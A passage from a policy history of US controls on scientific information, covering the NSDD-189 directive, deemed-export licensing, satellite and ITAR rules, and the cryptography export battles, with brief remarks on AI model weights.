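The White House did not adopt the Corson panel's recommendations at once. In December 1982 it ordered an interagency study, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which it said should lead to a policy to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. The study was due by March 1983, but the White House did not issue the directive until September 1985, and by then the emphasis had shifted from protecting such information to leaving it unrestricted. The directive, *National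 Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is dated 21 September, though writers at the time gave the 25th or the 27th.

The directive covers information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because their results ordinarily are restricted for commercial or security reasons.

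Because of the word "ordinarily," the definition depends on what a field usually publishes, not on how dangerous the results are. A study of a lethal virus is fundamental research if virologists normally publish such studies. If researchers in a field stop publishing, their work can fall outside the definition even though the science is the same.

NSDD-189's background passage repeats the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor contributor to Soviet gains, but adds that closer ties between government, universities and industry could create a bigger problem. The four-sentence policy that follows begins with the aim of keeping the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification.

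Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, so that researchers know the terms before they start. It must also review its grants periodically, so it can still classify a project that is under way. Agencies may not otherwise restrict the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

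Making classification the only way to restrict research protects openness partly because classification is burdensome. An official who wants to keep a result secret has to make a formal decision and apply the full system of clearances and secure handling. Many universities would then refuse the project, so the agency might lose the scientists it wanted. A milder restriction, such as a request to keep foreigners out of a seminar, would burden the official far less, and officials would probably use it more often.

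### The loophole

Critics noticed the final phrase immediately. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to a memorandum that the White House sent to cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum stressed that agencies could still control unclassified information wherever a statute expressly allowed it, and did not mention any need for openness or caution.

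The exception mattered because it covered the laws behind the EAR and the ITAR. Officials had relied on those rules in the conference disputes, so an agency might still be able to stop an unclassified talk without classifying anything. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), a Physics Today column, but called the exception a second and more subtle "out" that needed watching. He wrote that much would depend on how the Commerce Department redrafted its regulations.

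The current EAR exclusion for fundamental research closely follows the directive's definition, which removes much of the conflict for research that scientists intend to publish. But the Commerce Department can amend that exclusion through ordinary rule-making, so the protection that matters most to a laboratory comes from a regulation, not from NSDD-189.

The directive also departed from the Corson report. It gave universities more freedom by leaving out the grey area, along with the 60-day reviews and the limits on foreign participants that the panel would have allowed by contract. But it protected them less from export rules, because it left the EAR and the ITAR available, while the panel had wanted the government not to apply either to government-funded university research in the grey area. It also omitted the proposed record of restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists cites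 the writer Harold Relyea for the view that the directive reflected Corson's advice only imperfectly.

### From controlling results to vetting partners

Later administrations kept the policy. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001, after that year's terrorist attacks raised new fears about open science, and again in 2003. In 2008 the Defense Department sent the military services a memorandum on contracted fundamental research. The Association of American Universities (AAU) posted the memorandum under the heading *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The department issued a second memorandum, titled "Fundamental Research", in May 2010.

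By the late 2010s, officials had grown more concerned about China and about researchers who concealed foreign jobs or funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to study the problem. JASON's 2019 report, *Fundamental Research Security*, recommended that the government reaffirm the principles of NSDD-189 and treat undisclosed foreign ties as a matter of research integrity. It advised against new categories of controlled but unclassified research.

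In January 2021 President Trump issued NSPM-33, a memorandum on protecting government-funded research from foreign interference. The memorandum and related laws require researchers to disclose their outside ties, bar participation in certain foreign talent recruitment programmes, and require some universities to run security programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) explains that earlier controls, such as classification and export rules, restrict information, while the newer rules deal mainly with researchers' relationships and behaviour. Because of this difference, the service could write in May 2025 that the principles of NSDD-189 still largely governed federal research policy.

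The newer rules have become much stricter. According to the AAU, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a government list, and the 2026 act extends the restrictions. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced its own research security initiative in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. In July the NSF said it would ban the use of its money for research with entities that other agencies had flagged as security risks, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the NSF had previously decided such cases one by one, and that the ban would also cover the entities' employees.

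In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal funding (AIP, *The Week of Aug 24, 2026*, 2026). By October some institutions had cut foreign research ties in response (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026). A White House strategy released the same week as the order called for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects (Nextgov, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, 2026). The strategy also tightened limits on transferring know-how to China in fields including AI.

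These measures are hard to reconcile with the directive, which forbids restrictions on the conduct of unclassified fundamental research as well as on its publication. Rules about whom a physicist may work with appear to restrict conduct. The directive's exception for statutes covers such rules where Congress has legislated, as it has for Pentagon funding. The NSF's ban is harder to justify this way unless the agency can cite a law that provides for it. Critics feared that the wording of the exception would allow export rules to apply to university teaching, and it now also supports limits on who may collaborate.

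### Keep it, narrow it or replace it?

In 2024, JASON again concluded that the principles of NSDD-189 remained valid. But it also listed changes since 1985, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Civilian companies now produce more of the innovations that matter to armed forces, and academic research is closer to commercial products. China, unlike the Soviet Union, is a strong economic competitor and has a policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors.

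These changes weaken two of the Corson panel's premises. The panel thought that Soviet weapons designers would be slow to use new science, which is much harder to assume about China. It also relied on a wide gap between a published result and a working product, which has narrowed in some fields. Supporters of tighter rules add that collaboration can be one-sided when Chinese partners do not share their data and results.

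The case for keeping the directive is that restrictions could harm American research, a concern Corson would have recognised. More than 20 percent of the American science and engineering workforce was born abroad, and restrictions may discourage others from coming. Universities also have to carry out whatever rules agencies write. The NSF has already dropped some of its most controversial proposals, but research groups still warn that the remaining limits could complicate compliance and discourage partnerships that benefit the United States (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

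Congress could narrow the policy without repealing it. The Congressional Research Service mentions the option of identifying particular fields, such as quantum research, for closer scrutiny. This would bring back something like Corson's grey area, and it would have the same problem if the list of fields kept growing, as the list of critical technologies did after 1979. A full replacement would have to let agencies restrict unclassified results directly. Little evidence supports that step, because most of the recent concern is about undisclosed ties and one-sided partnerships, which a secrecy rule would not address.

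### What the directive does not protect

NSDD-189 is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so a later president can change or withdraw it without asking Congress. It gives scientists no right to publish and sets out no appeal or remedy for a researcher whose agency ignores it. An agency can also avoid the directive by declining to fund a project, or by funding it as development instead of research.

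The directive barely addresses research without government funding. Branscomb thought that it covered open, non-proprietary research in corporate laboratories in principle, because the definition of fundamental research does not depend on where people do it. But the directive's purpose and its ban on restrictions both refer to federally funded research. A company could probably claim protection for work that it did under a federal grant and intended to publish, but not for a model that it trained with its own money.

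A university group that trained a model with an NSF grant and planned to release the weights would therefore have a good argument that its work was fundamental research. The NSF would have to classify the project or find a statute that allowed some other restriction. However, private companies train the most capable models, and many keep the weights secret for commercial reasons, which makes that work proprietary under the directive's definition. Officials also cannot easily classify weights that a company trained without a government contract, so they would have to rely on the statutes in the directive's exception, above all the export laws.

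## How do deemed-export rules work in a laboratory, and what have they achieved?

Of the laws that NSDD-189 leaves in force, the export rules interfere most with everyday laboratory work, because explaining controlled technology to a foreign student can count as a deemed export. The rule is meant to control knowledge that people may later take back to their home countries.

The rule was narrower before 1994. A release inside the United States then counted as an export only if the person responsible knew or intended that the data would go abroad, according to *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), a report by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The department dropped that condition in 1994, apparently because companies had asked for clearer wording. The inspector general's staff found that the department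 had very little information about the change.

### From a conversation to a licence

A university that wants to bring a foreign researcher into a project has to work through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the information is subject to the EAR at all. Published material, ordinary teaching and the results of fundamental research are not.
2. It finds the technology on the Commerce Department's control list and sees for which countries it needs a licence. The same design file might need one for China and none for Canada.
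3. It establishes the researcher's citizenship and residence status.
4. It works out whether the job will involve a release of the controlled technology.
5. If so, it applies for a licence and waits for the answer before giving access.

The rule covers documents and also the kind of tacit knowledge that had worried the Corson panel. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a staff guide, includes skills training and working knowledge in its definition of technology. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, lists hands-on training with controlled equipment as a form of release.

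*Deemed exports*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that permanent residents are exempt. This can have odd results. An Iranian engineer might stop needing a licence overnight because her green card arrived, though nothing else about her has changed.

The employer or host, not the researcher, applies for the licence. At the time of the 2004 report, Commerce sent every deemed-export application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and asked the FBI to check the researcher's name. The FBI sometimes found adverse information. The CIA had stopped reviewing these applications in October 2001 because its checks had found little. BIS could also attach conditions to a licence, for instance barring the employee from exposure to defence contracts or requiring the employer to monitor the employee's use of powerful computers.

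### One student, three projects

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student, in the United States on a student visa, joins a university group that designs lasers, and the control list requires a licence to send this kind of laser technology to China.

In one version, the National Science Foundation funds the work, the grant does not restrict publication or who may take part, and the group intends to publish everything it finds. The fundamental research exclusion then covers the results from the moment they arise, so the student can see raw data, discuss the design and read drafts months before publication without a licence. Sharing a manufacturer's unpublished manual for one of the instruments could still require a licence.

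If the group accepts a term that lets the sponsor veto publication, it gives up the exclusion, and the university needs a licence before it shows the student any controlled results. It may not need one for a Canadian student. Which group meetings the first student can attend therefore depends on a clause that the university's grants office agreed to, perhaps before she arrived.

Research still qualifies for the exclusion if a sponsor reviews the manuscript solely to protect patent rights or to catch its own confidential information. But it can be hard to tell which reviews disqualify research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, had introduced a board that cleared all its publications for sensitive material. The Commerce Department OIG thought this might disqualify NIST's research, and BIS said it needed more information before it could decide.

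In the last version, a company lends the group its proprietary design files and manufacturing know-how, but leaves the group free to publish its own findings. The files are controlled from the start and stay controlled whatever the group publishes. The university can apply for a licence, or it can keep the files on a restricted computer and give the student the publishable part of the project. The second option works only if she can do her part without the company's methods. Otherwise, she must wait for the licence or change her thesis topic.

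### The quarrel over "use"

Laboratory equipment caused more trouble than research results did. The EAR defined the "use" of equipment as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling *and* refurbishing it. Some senior licensing officials took the "and" literally and counted instructions as controlled "use" technology only if they covered all six activities. On that reading, a student who only learned to operate a controlled machine needed no licence.

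The inspector general objected in 2004 that one person would rarely do all six jobs, which left little for the rule to control. BIS also held that "use" technology for controlled equipment needed a licence even when the research was fundamental, and many laboratories had not realised this. NIST had a five-axis machine tool, whose uses included making missile parts and uranium centrifuges, in a laboratory with about 45 foreign guest researchers. It was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual. NIST did not know what other controlled equipment it owned.

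The report recommended that BIS change the definition of "use" and base licence requirements on a person's country of birth, whatever passport they now held. COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), from an association of research universities, said the recommendations were causing "grave concern" among universities. To comply, a university would have needed to list the controlled instruments in all its laboratories and record the birthplace of everyone who learned to operate them.

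BIS asked for public comments on both changes in March 2005 and received more than 300, many of them from universities and companies that objected. It withdrew the proposal in May 2006, so the definition of "use" still required all six activities, and a person's nationality still depended on their most recent citizenship or residency.

BIS then asked a Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, to review the wider problem. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it, but the government did not. The committee wanted stronger protection for a much smaller set of technologies, and a simpler process for institutions that had shown they could protect them. It agreed with the inspector general that a person's latest passport is weak evidence of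 their loyalties, but recommended examining their ties more fully instead of testing for birthplace.

The inspector general was right that if only complete instructions count, a foreign researcher can learn to run a sensitive machine without the government knowing. But the universities were also right that requiring licences for every instrument would have heavily burdened thousands of people to stop a few. The 2004 report gave no estimate of how much technology had leaked this way.

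### When satellites became arms

The ITAR also restrict the release of technical data to foreigners inside the United States, and they are stricter than the EAR. Satellite research came under the ITAR in March 1999. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress responded in 1998 by moving commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's control list, under the EAR, to the State Department's arms list, under the ITAR.

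The move also applied to scientific spacecraft. A university group that built an instrument for a NASA mission had to work out whether its foreign students and European partners were allowed to see the design data. Fundamental research was exempt, but the exemption did not clearly cover much of a spacecraft's hardware and unpublished engineering detail. Some groups kept foreign students off such projects. In 2002 the State Department let universities share more with nationals of NATO members and other allies, but this did not help students from China or India.

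In January 2013 Congress passed a law allowing the move to be reversed, and most commercial and scientific satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. By then the stricter rules had given foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American components. The European company Thales Alenia Space had sold satellites that it advertised as free of ITAR parts, which Chinese rockets could therefore launch. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* shows that the Commerce Department processed 670 applications for spacecraft and related items that year and denied two.

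### The professor who went to prison

Prosecutors seldom charge academics for sharing data with students. The best-known exception is John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. He worked under a subcontract from Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company with an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which would help steer a drone by ionising the air close to its wings. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's technical data, and in 2006 he took some of the data on a trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him about the rules.

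In September 2008 a federal jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defence data without a licence. The judge sentenced him in July 2009 to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. Roth was charged under the arms export laws, not the EAR, but his position resembled that of the laser group with the company's files because restricted know-how had come into a university from outside. Prosecutors had to prove that he exported the data and knew he was breaking the law, but not that China or Iran had gained anything.

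Most export cases still involve physical goods. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists cases that mostly concern firearms, aircraft parts, electronics and other goods. BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies that year, according to the report.

### Who gets a licence

Deemed exports are a small part of the licensing system. In fiscal 2003 they accounted for about 846 of 12,446 license applications, or 7 percent. BIS approved 777, returned 60 without a decision and rejected nine. From fiscal 2000 through 2003, it processed 3,545 deemed-export applications and rejected 19, about one in 190.

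*BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that approval rates for exports to China depend on whether returned applications are counted. The same is true of deemed exports. In fiscal 2003, BIS approved 92 percent of deemed-export applications if returned ones are counted, and 99 percent if they are not. Neither figure shows how many people the rule kept out, because an employer who expects a refusal, or can't wait for an answer, may hire someone else.

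About 85 percent of the 2003 applications were for nationals of countries "of concern", a list that then included India and Israel as well as China, Iran and Russia. Computers were the most common technology, with 661 applications, followed by telecommunications and information security with 357 and electronics with 338. One application can cover several technologies. Nobody applied to release nuclear technology. Four large companies accounted for more than 60 percent of all applications.

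The number of licences had grown by the late 2010s. The Commerce Department reported approving 1,388 in 2016, 809 of them (58 percent) for Chinese nationals, and 1,406 in 2017, 781 of them (56 percent) for Chinese nationals.

Even nationals of countries under broad American embargoes could get a licence. BIS had a general policy of denying licences for Iran and Iraq, but between fiscal 2000 and 2003 it approved 78 of 107 applications for their citizens, all but two of them Iranians. It relied on a 1997 legal opinion that a ban on exports to a country did not cover that country's nationals in the United States. The inspector general found this hard to reconcile with a rule that treats a release to an Iranian as an export to Iran.

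### Do universities comply?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has reviewed these controls several times. In 2002 it urged the Commerce Department to do more to stop foreign employees of American companies from diverting technology, as *Congress' Agency Finds Problems with Tech Export Controls* (2002) reported, though the department disputed some of GAO's findings. In 2006 GAO found that universities relied heavily on the fundamental research exclusion, and that the agencies had not properly assessed whether this left controlled information exposed. In 2011 it said the controls still needed improvement, according to *GAO Report GAO-11-354*, a notice from NAFSA, an association for international education. In 2020 GAO looked at nine universities and found gaps in how they assessed risks, trained staff and audited their own compliance.

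Universities have also reported their own possible deemed-export violations to BIS. It received nine such disclosures, four of which involved Iranian nationals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Most of these universities had not understood the rules. Nine is few for a country with hundreds of research universities, but the total includes only problems that universities noticed and chose to report.

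By the end of fiscal 2023, BIS had assigned a special agent to each of 29 universities whose work it considered more exposed to security risks. This may prevent some mistakes, particularly where staff don't know that sharing a manual or giving a training session can require a licence, but it will do less to stop someone who, like Roth, has already been warned.

### What the rule costs and what it prevents

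The drawbacks of deemed-export rules are fairly easy to see, because the people affected can describe them. In 2018 Xiao Wang, a Chinese engineer who had lived in the United States for eight years, accepted a job at the American unit of ASML, a Dutch maker of chip manufacturing equipment. Wu recounts in *Casualties of trade war* that the Commerce Department took more than three months to consider the licence application and then refused it. The company already had Chinese employees. *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*, by Lin, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that approvals which had taken a few weeks were taking six to eight months. The delays affected hundreds of jobs at companies including Intel and Qualcomm, and some candidates went elsewhere.

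These accounts come from companies and from people who lost jobs, so they probably describe some of the worst cases. The average licence application of any kind took 38 days in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in calendar 2025. But the government has treated the burden as serious. When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. American companies could therefore show the newly controlled technology to Chinese employees in the United States without a licence. Commerce Department OIG's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024) reports that officials thought access to foreign talent mattered more to national security than the risk that Chinese employees would pass the technology on illegally. BIS asked the public about the exclusion in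 2023, and most commenters wanted to keep it. They said that licences would interfere with recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff. In June 2026, however, the department applied the deemed-export rule to two AI models.

There is much less evidence that the rule has prevented technology from spreading. The 19 refusals between 2000 and 2003 blocked access through those applications, but they do not show whether the technology reached the same countries by another route, or whether the people refused would have passed anything on. The FBI's adverse findings suggest that the checks sometimes identified a real risk, but the 2004 report does not give their number or describe their contents. Some employers may also have kept sensitive work away from foreign staff without applying for a licence. This would be a real effect of the rule, but it would not appear in licence statistics.

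BIS also did not monitor whether employers kept to the conditions of their licences. In 2004 it told the inspector general that it lacked the resources to do so. The auditors could not examine 111 licences as fully as they wanted because a technical fault kept BIS from retrieving the supporting documents. Twenty years later, BIS was relying partly on companies' own controls over foreign employees' access to the chip technology it had exempted. The Commerce Department OIG found that BIS had no programme to assess whether those controls worked. BIS replied that it would do more outreach to the companies, and agreed to take steps to reduce the risk.

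## Why did controls on cryptography fail to stop publication, and what did they slow?

Deemed-export rules limit who may see a file inside a laboratory, but they do little to stop its author from publishing it. The United States struggled with that problem in cryptography for more than 20 years. Until the 1970s, most advanced American work on codes was done at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts those of other countries. Then banks and computer companies began to need encryption, and university researchers took up the subject. Officials tried to control what the researchers published. When that failed, they controlled what companies could sell abroad, which worked better and lasted until 2000.

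### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate in secret without agreeing on a key beforehand. The following spring Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, RSA. It worked because computers could multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but nobody knew a quick way to recover them from the product.

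According to the NSA's declassified internal history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". One option was to apply the ITAR, the arms export rules. Joseph Meyer, an employee who favoured this option, did not wait for the agency to decide. In July 1977 he wrote from his home address to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on similar work. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution.

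Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff would not tell him. At the symposium in October, he presented two students' work for them because Stanford could defend a professor more easily. The students stood on the stage as he spoke. Rivest's group stopped mailing out its paper on RSA while MIT's lawyers considered the letter, and then resumed. About 7,000 people asked for a copy, and the government prosecuted nobody.

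The Patent Office could issue invention secrecy orders, which had legal force, unlike Meyer's letter. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the office ordered Davida not to disclose how the device worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. But the Patent Office had no application to act on when a researcher published a paper without seeking a patent.

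### Review before publication

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977, first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control over trade or universities, and the bill did not pass.

Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography. It already reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the NSF, but it had missed the importance of the one that funded RSA because Rivest had worded it so generally. In 1980 it warned the NSF that publishing the probable results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his research if it funded him. The White House decided that both agencies would fund cryptography. The NSF funded Adleman's project, but required him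 to report any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

That practice resembled the scheme which researchers and the NSA eventually agreed on. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial of voluntary review, which worked as follows:

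1. The author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA promptly asks for any changes, deletions or delay, and explains them as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the advice.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA should instead do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

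According to Wallerstein, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982, saw a security problem in two, and resolved both cases with the authors. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, written after about two years of the trial, reports that the NSA reviewed 35 papers and suggested "minor changes" in two. The field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so on either count the NSA saw a good share of the work.

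The trial was planned for two years but was still running when a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery reported on it (USACM, 1994). The panel found that there had been few requests and that researchers did not feel imposed upon. It also found that some authors had not published, at the NSA's request. The review therefore suppressed a little research, though only with the authors' consent. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also found no long-term chilling effect, but it relied on the panel's report. Inman later recalled that the scheme "fell apart" after a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied.

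The NSA was not entirely satisfied, because journals and the agency received manuscripts at the same time and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper would get out. But the most important papers of the period, on public-key cryptography and RSA, had appeared years before the review began.

### Munitions licences and 40-bit keys

A company that wants to sell software worldwide is easy to find and has a great deal to lose, so it is much easier to control than a researcher with a paper. The government classed encryption as a munition and required a licence for each export, specific to a product and customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that this suited commerce badly because approval took weeks or months, and companies that sold through dealers often did not know their final customers. The law also let officials refuse a licence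 even if the buyer could easily get equivalent equipment elsewhere.

Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products that used two of the company's ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits.

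A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so, at roughly 400,000 a second. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's cipher for unclassified data since 1977, used 56 bits, a compromise between the 48 that the NSA wanted and the 64 that its designers at IBM had planned. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 2¹⁶ times as long, or about 5,500 years. An intelligence agency with specialised machines could search far faster. Banks and armies needed much the same protection from such an agency, so no key length would have been safe enough for banks but useless to armies.

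Weak encryption also troubled the NSA, because an interception system has a fraction of a second to select messages to record, which is hard when they are scrambled. The USACM panel listed this among the reasons for export control, along with keeping strong ciphers from foreigners and tracking new products that the NSA might one day have to break.

### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He released it for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year whether this broke export law. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

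By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Anyone abroad who bought the book could turn it back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book's publication. Officials avoided claiming that printed source code fell outside the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but maintained that they could control the same code in electronic form. Daniel Bernstein, Peter Junger and Philip Karn each went to court to challenge the controls on code.

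Nobody could use this loophole for a large AI model. If each weight took two printed characters and a page held 4,000, a trillion weights would fill 500 million pages. But PGP had spread abroad as an electronic file well before the book came out, and a developer can post weights online the same way.

### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

The government also tried to permit strong encryption while keeping a way to read it. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher. Two federal agencies would each hold part of a copy of each chip's key. Almost all the written comments opposed the proposal, and although the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994, few people bought the chip. Officials then offered looser export rules to companies that promised to build in similar access, and later dropped that condition.

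| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption exports from the State Department. For 1997 and 1998, companies can export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promise to develop "key recovery", a new name for access to keys. |
| September 1998 | The government relaxes the rules on 56-bit products further. |
| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering. Retail products need a single government review, which should take no more than 30 days. |
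| July 2000 | Companies no longer need a licence to export encryption to the European Union and several other close partners. |

The 1998 change came too late, because customers had come to expect 128-bit keys, which cost little more to use. The government still kept some control after 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes reviews before sale and reports after export, with licensing for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and armed forces.

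Under a separate provision of the January 2000 rule, people no longer needed permission to post encryption source code on the web, but they had to notify the bureau when they did. Diffie and Landau thought even this requirement might be an unconstitutional restraint on publication, and that it served little purpose because the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. In 2021, the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for most code that uses standard cryptography. With a similar rule for weights, officials would know which models were about to spread, but the rule would not stop any of them.

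### Why the government gave way

Industry argued mainly that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that more countries were making such products. A SANS Institute paper quotes a press report of an industry-sponsored study, apparently the same one, that counted 805 products from 35 countries. That count shows how widely the knowledge had spread, but it doesn't measure the products' quality or sales. Foreign laws also closed some markets. In 1994 France allowed only ciphers registered with its government, and South Korea, Taiwan and China banned private encryption.

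Expert advice and litigation had less visible effects. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, 13 of whose 16 members had received security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The administration did not immediately act on this conclusion. Bernstein won in two federal courts, but the government issued the 2000 rule before a larger panel of appeal judges could rehear the case. The risk of a final defeat probably helps explain why the rule treated source code so leniently.

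Pressure from Congress best fits the timing of the administration's decision to relax controls on encryption exports. In 1999 five House committees approved a bill to free those exports, and a Senate committee approved another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The administration announced its decision that September, as the House bill was heading for a vote. By changing the regulations itself, it avoided a statute that it could not later revise. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. The armed forces also wanted cheaper off-the-shelf software with good security, which companies had little reason to build if they could not export it.

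Open-source software would have weakened the controls in any case. Programmers abroad could add encryption to an American operating system if they had its source code. When loose groups of volunteers in several countries developed software together, officials had no single exporter to license.

### Late arrival in ordinary products

The controls delayed ordinary products much more than they contained knowledge. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls kept strong encryption out of products inside the United States, where it was legal. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second version with stronger encryption for Americans would have cost more, had to work with the export version, and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. So companies often built the weaker version for everyone.

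The NSA denied this in written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). It said that it approved more than 90 percent of the encryption export licences referred to it and knew of no American firm that export rules had prevented from making or using encryption at home. But the approval rate leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never developed.

Lack of demand explains some of the delay. Inman recalled that good encryption was available for years before many people outside governments wanted it, and that the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. The controls therefore probably mattered most in the 1990s, when online shopping and email created a mass market. For example, in 1992 AT&T announced the first telephone encryption device from a major corporation. It used DES, but after the government proposed the Clipper chip, AT&T used that instead.

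People determined to get strong encryption could download PGP throughout this period. Someone seeking model weights for a cyberattack is likely to be at least as determined, so the delay in ordinary products is a poor guide to how long a similar rule would delay them. The delay also left American companies exposed. Inman later said that if he faced the same choice again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect private as well as government information. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of the damage that weak security outside government can do.

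Some of the weak encryption outlasted the rules. In the 1990s, browser makers produced export versions with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit RSA keys (public-key systems need longer keys for the same strength), and websites had to accept these to serve foreign users. Many servers and browsers still supported the old settings in 2015, when researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could make a modern browser and website use a 512-bit key. By then, the attacker could break such a key with rented computers and read or alter traffic that both sides treated as secure. Browser makers and website operators had to remove the export settings 15 years after the government stopped requiring them.

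## What happened when governments asked biologists to withhold results?

Like the cryptographers who sent manuscripts to the NSA, American biologists hoped that voluntary restraint would spare them compulsory review. NSDD-189 had left unclassified research alone, which the Federation of American Scientists believed put the burden of regulation on scientists. Few biologists thought much about this until the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators. Journals and the government then built a system that let officials ask scientists to withhold a result, but not order them to. The system faced its hardest test in 2011, over two papers on bird flu. Journals eventually published both, and the government turned its attention to earlier stages of research, when scientists apply for grants and obtain materials.

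### Editors and advisers

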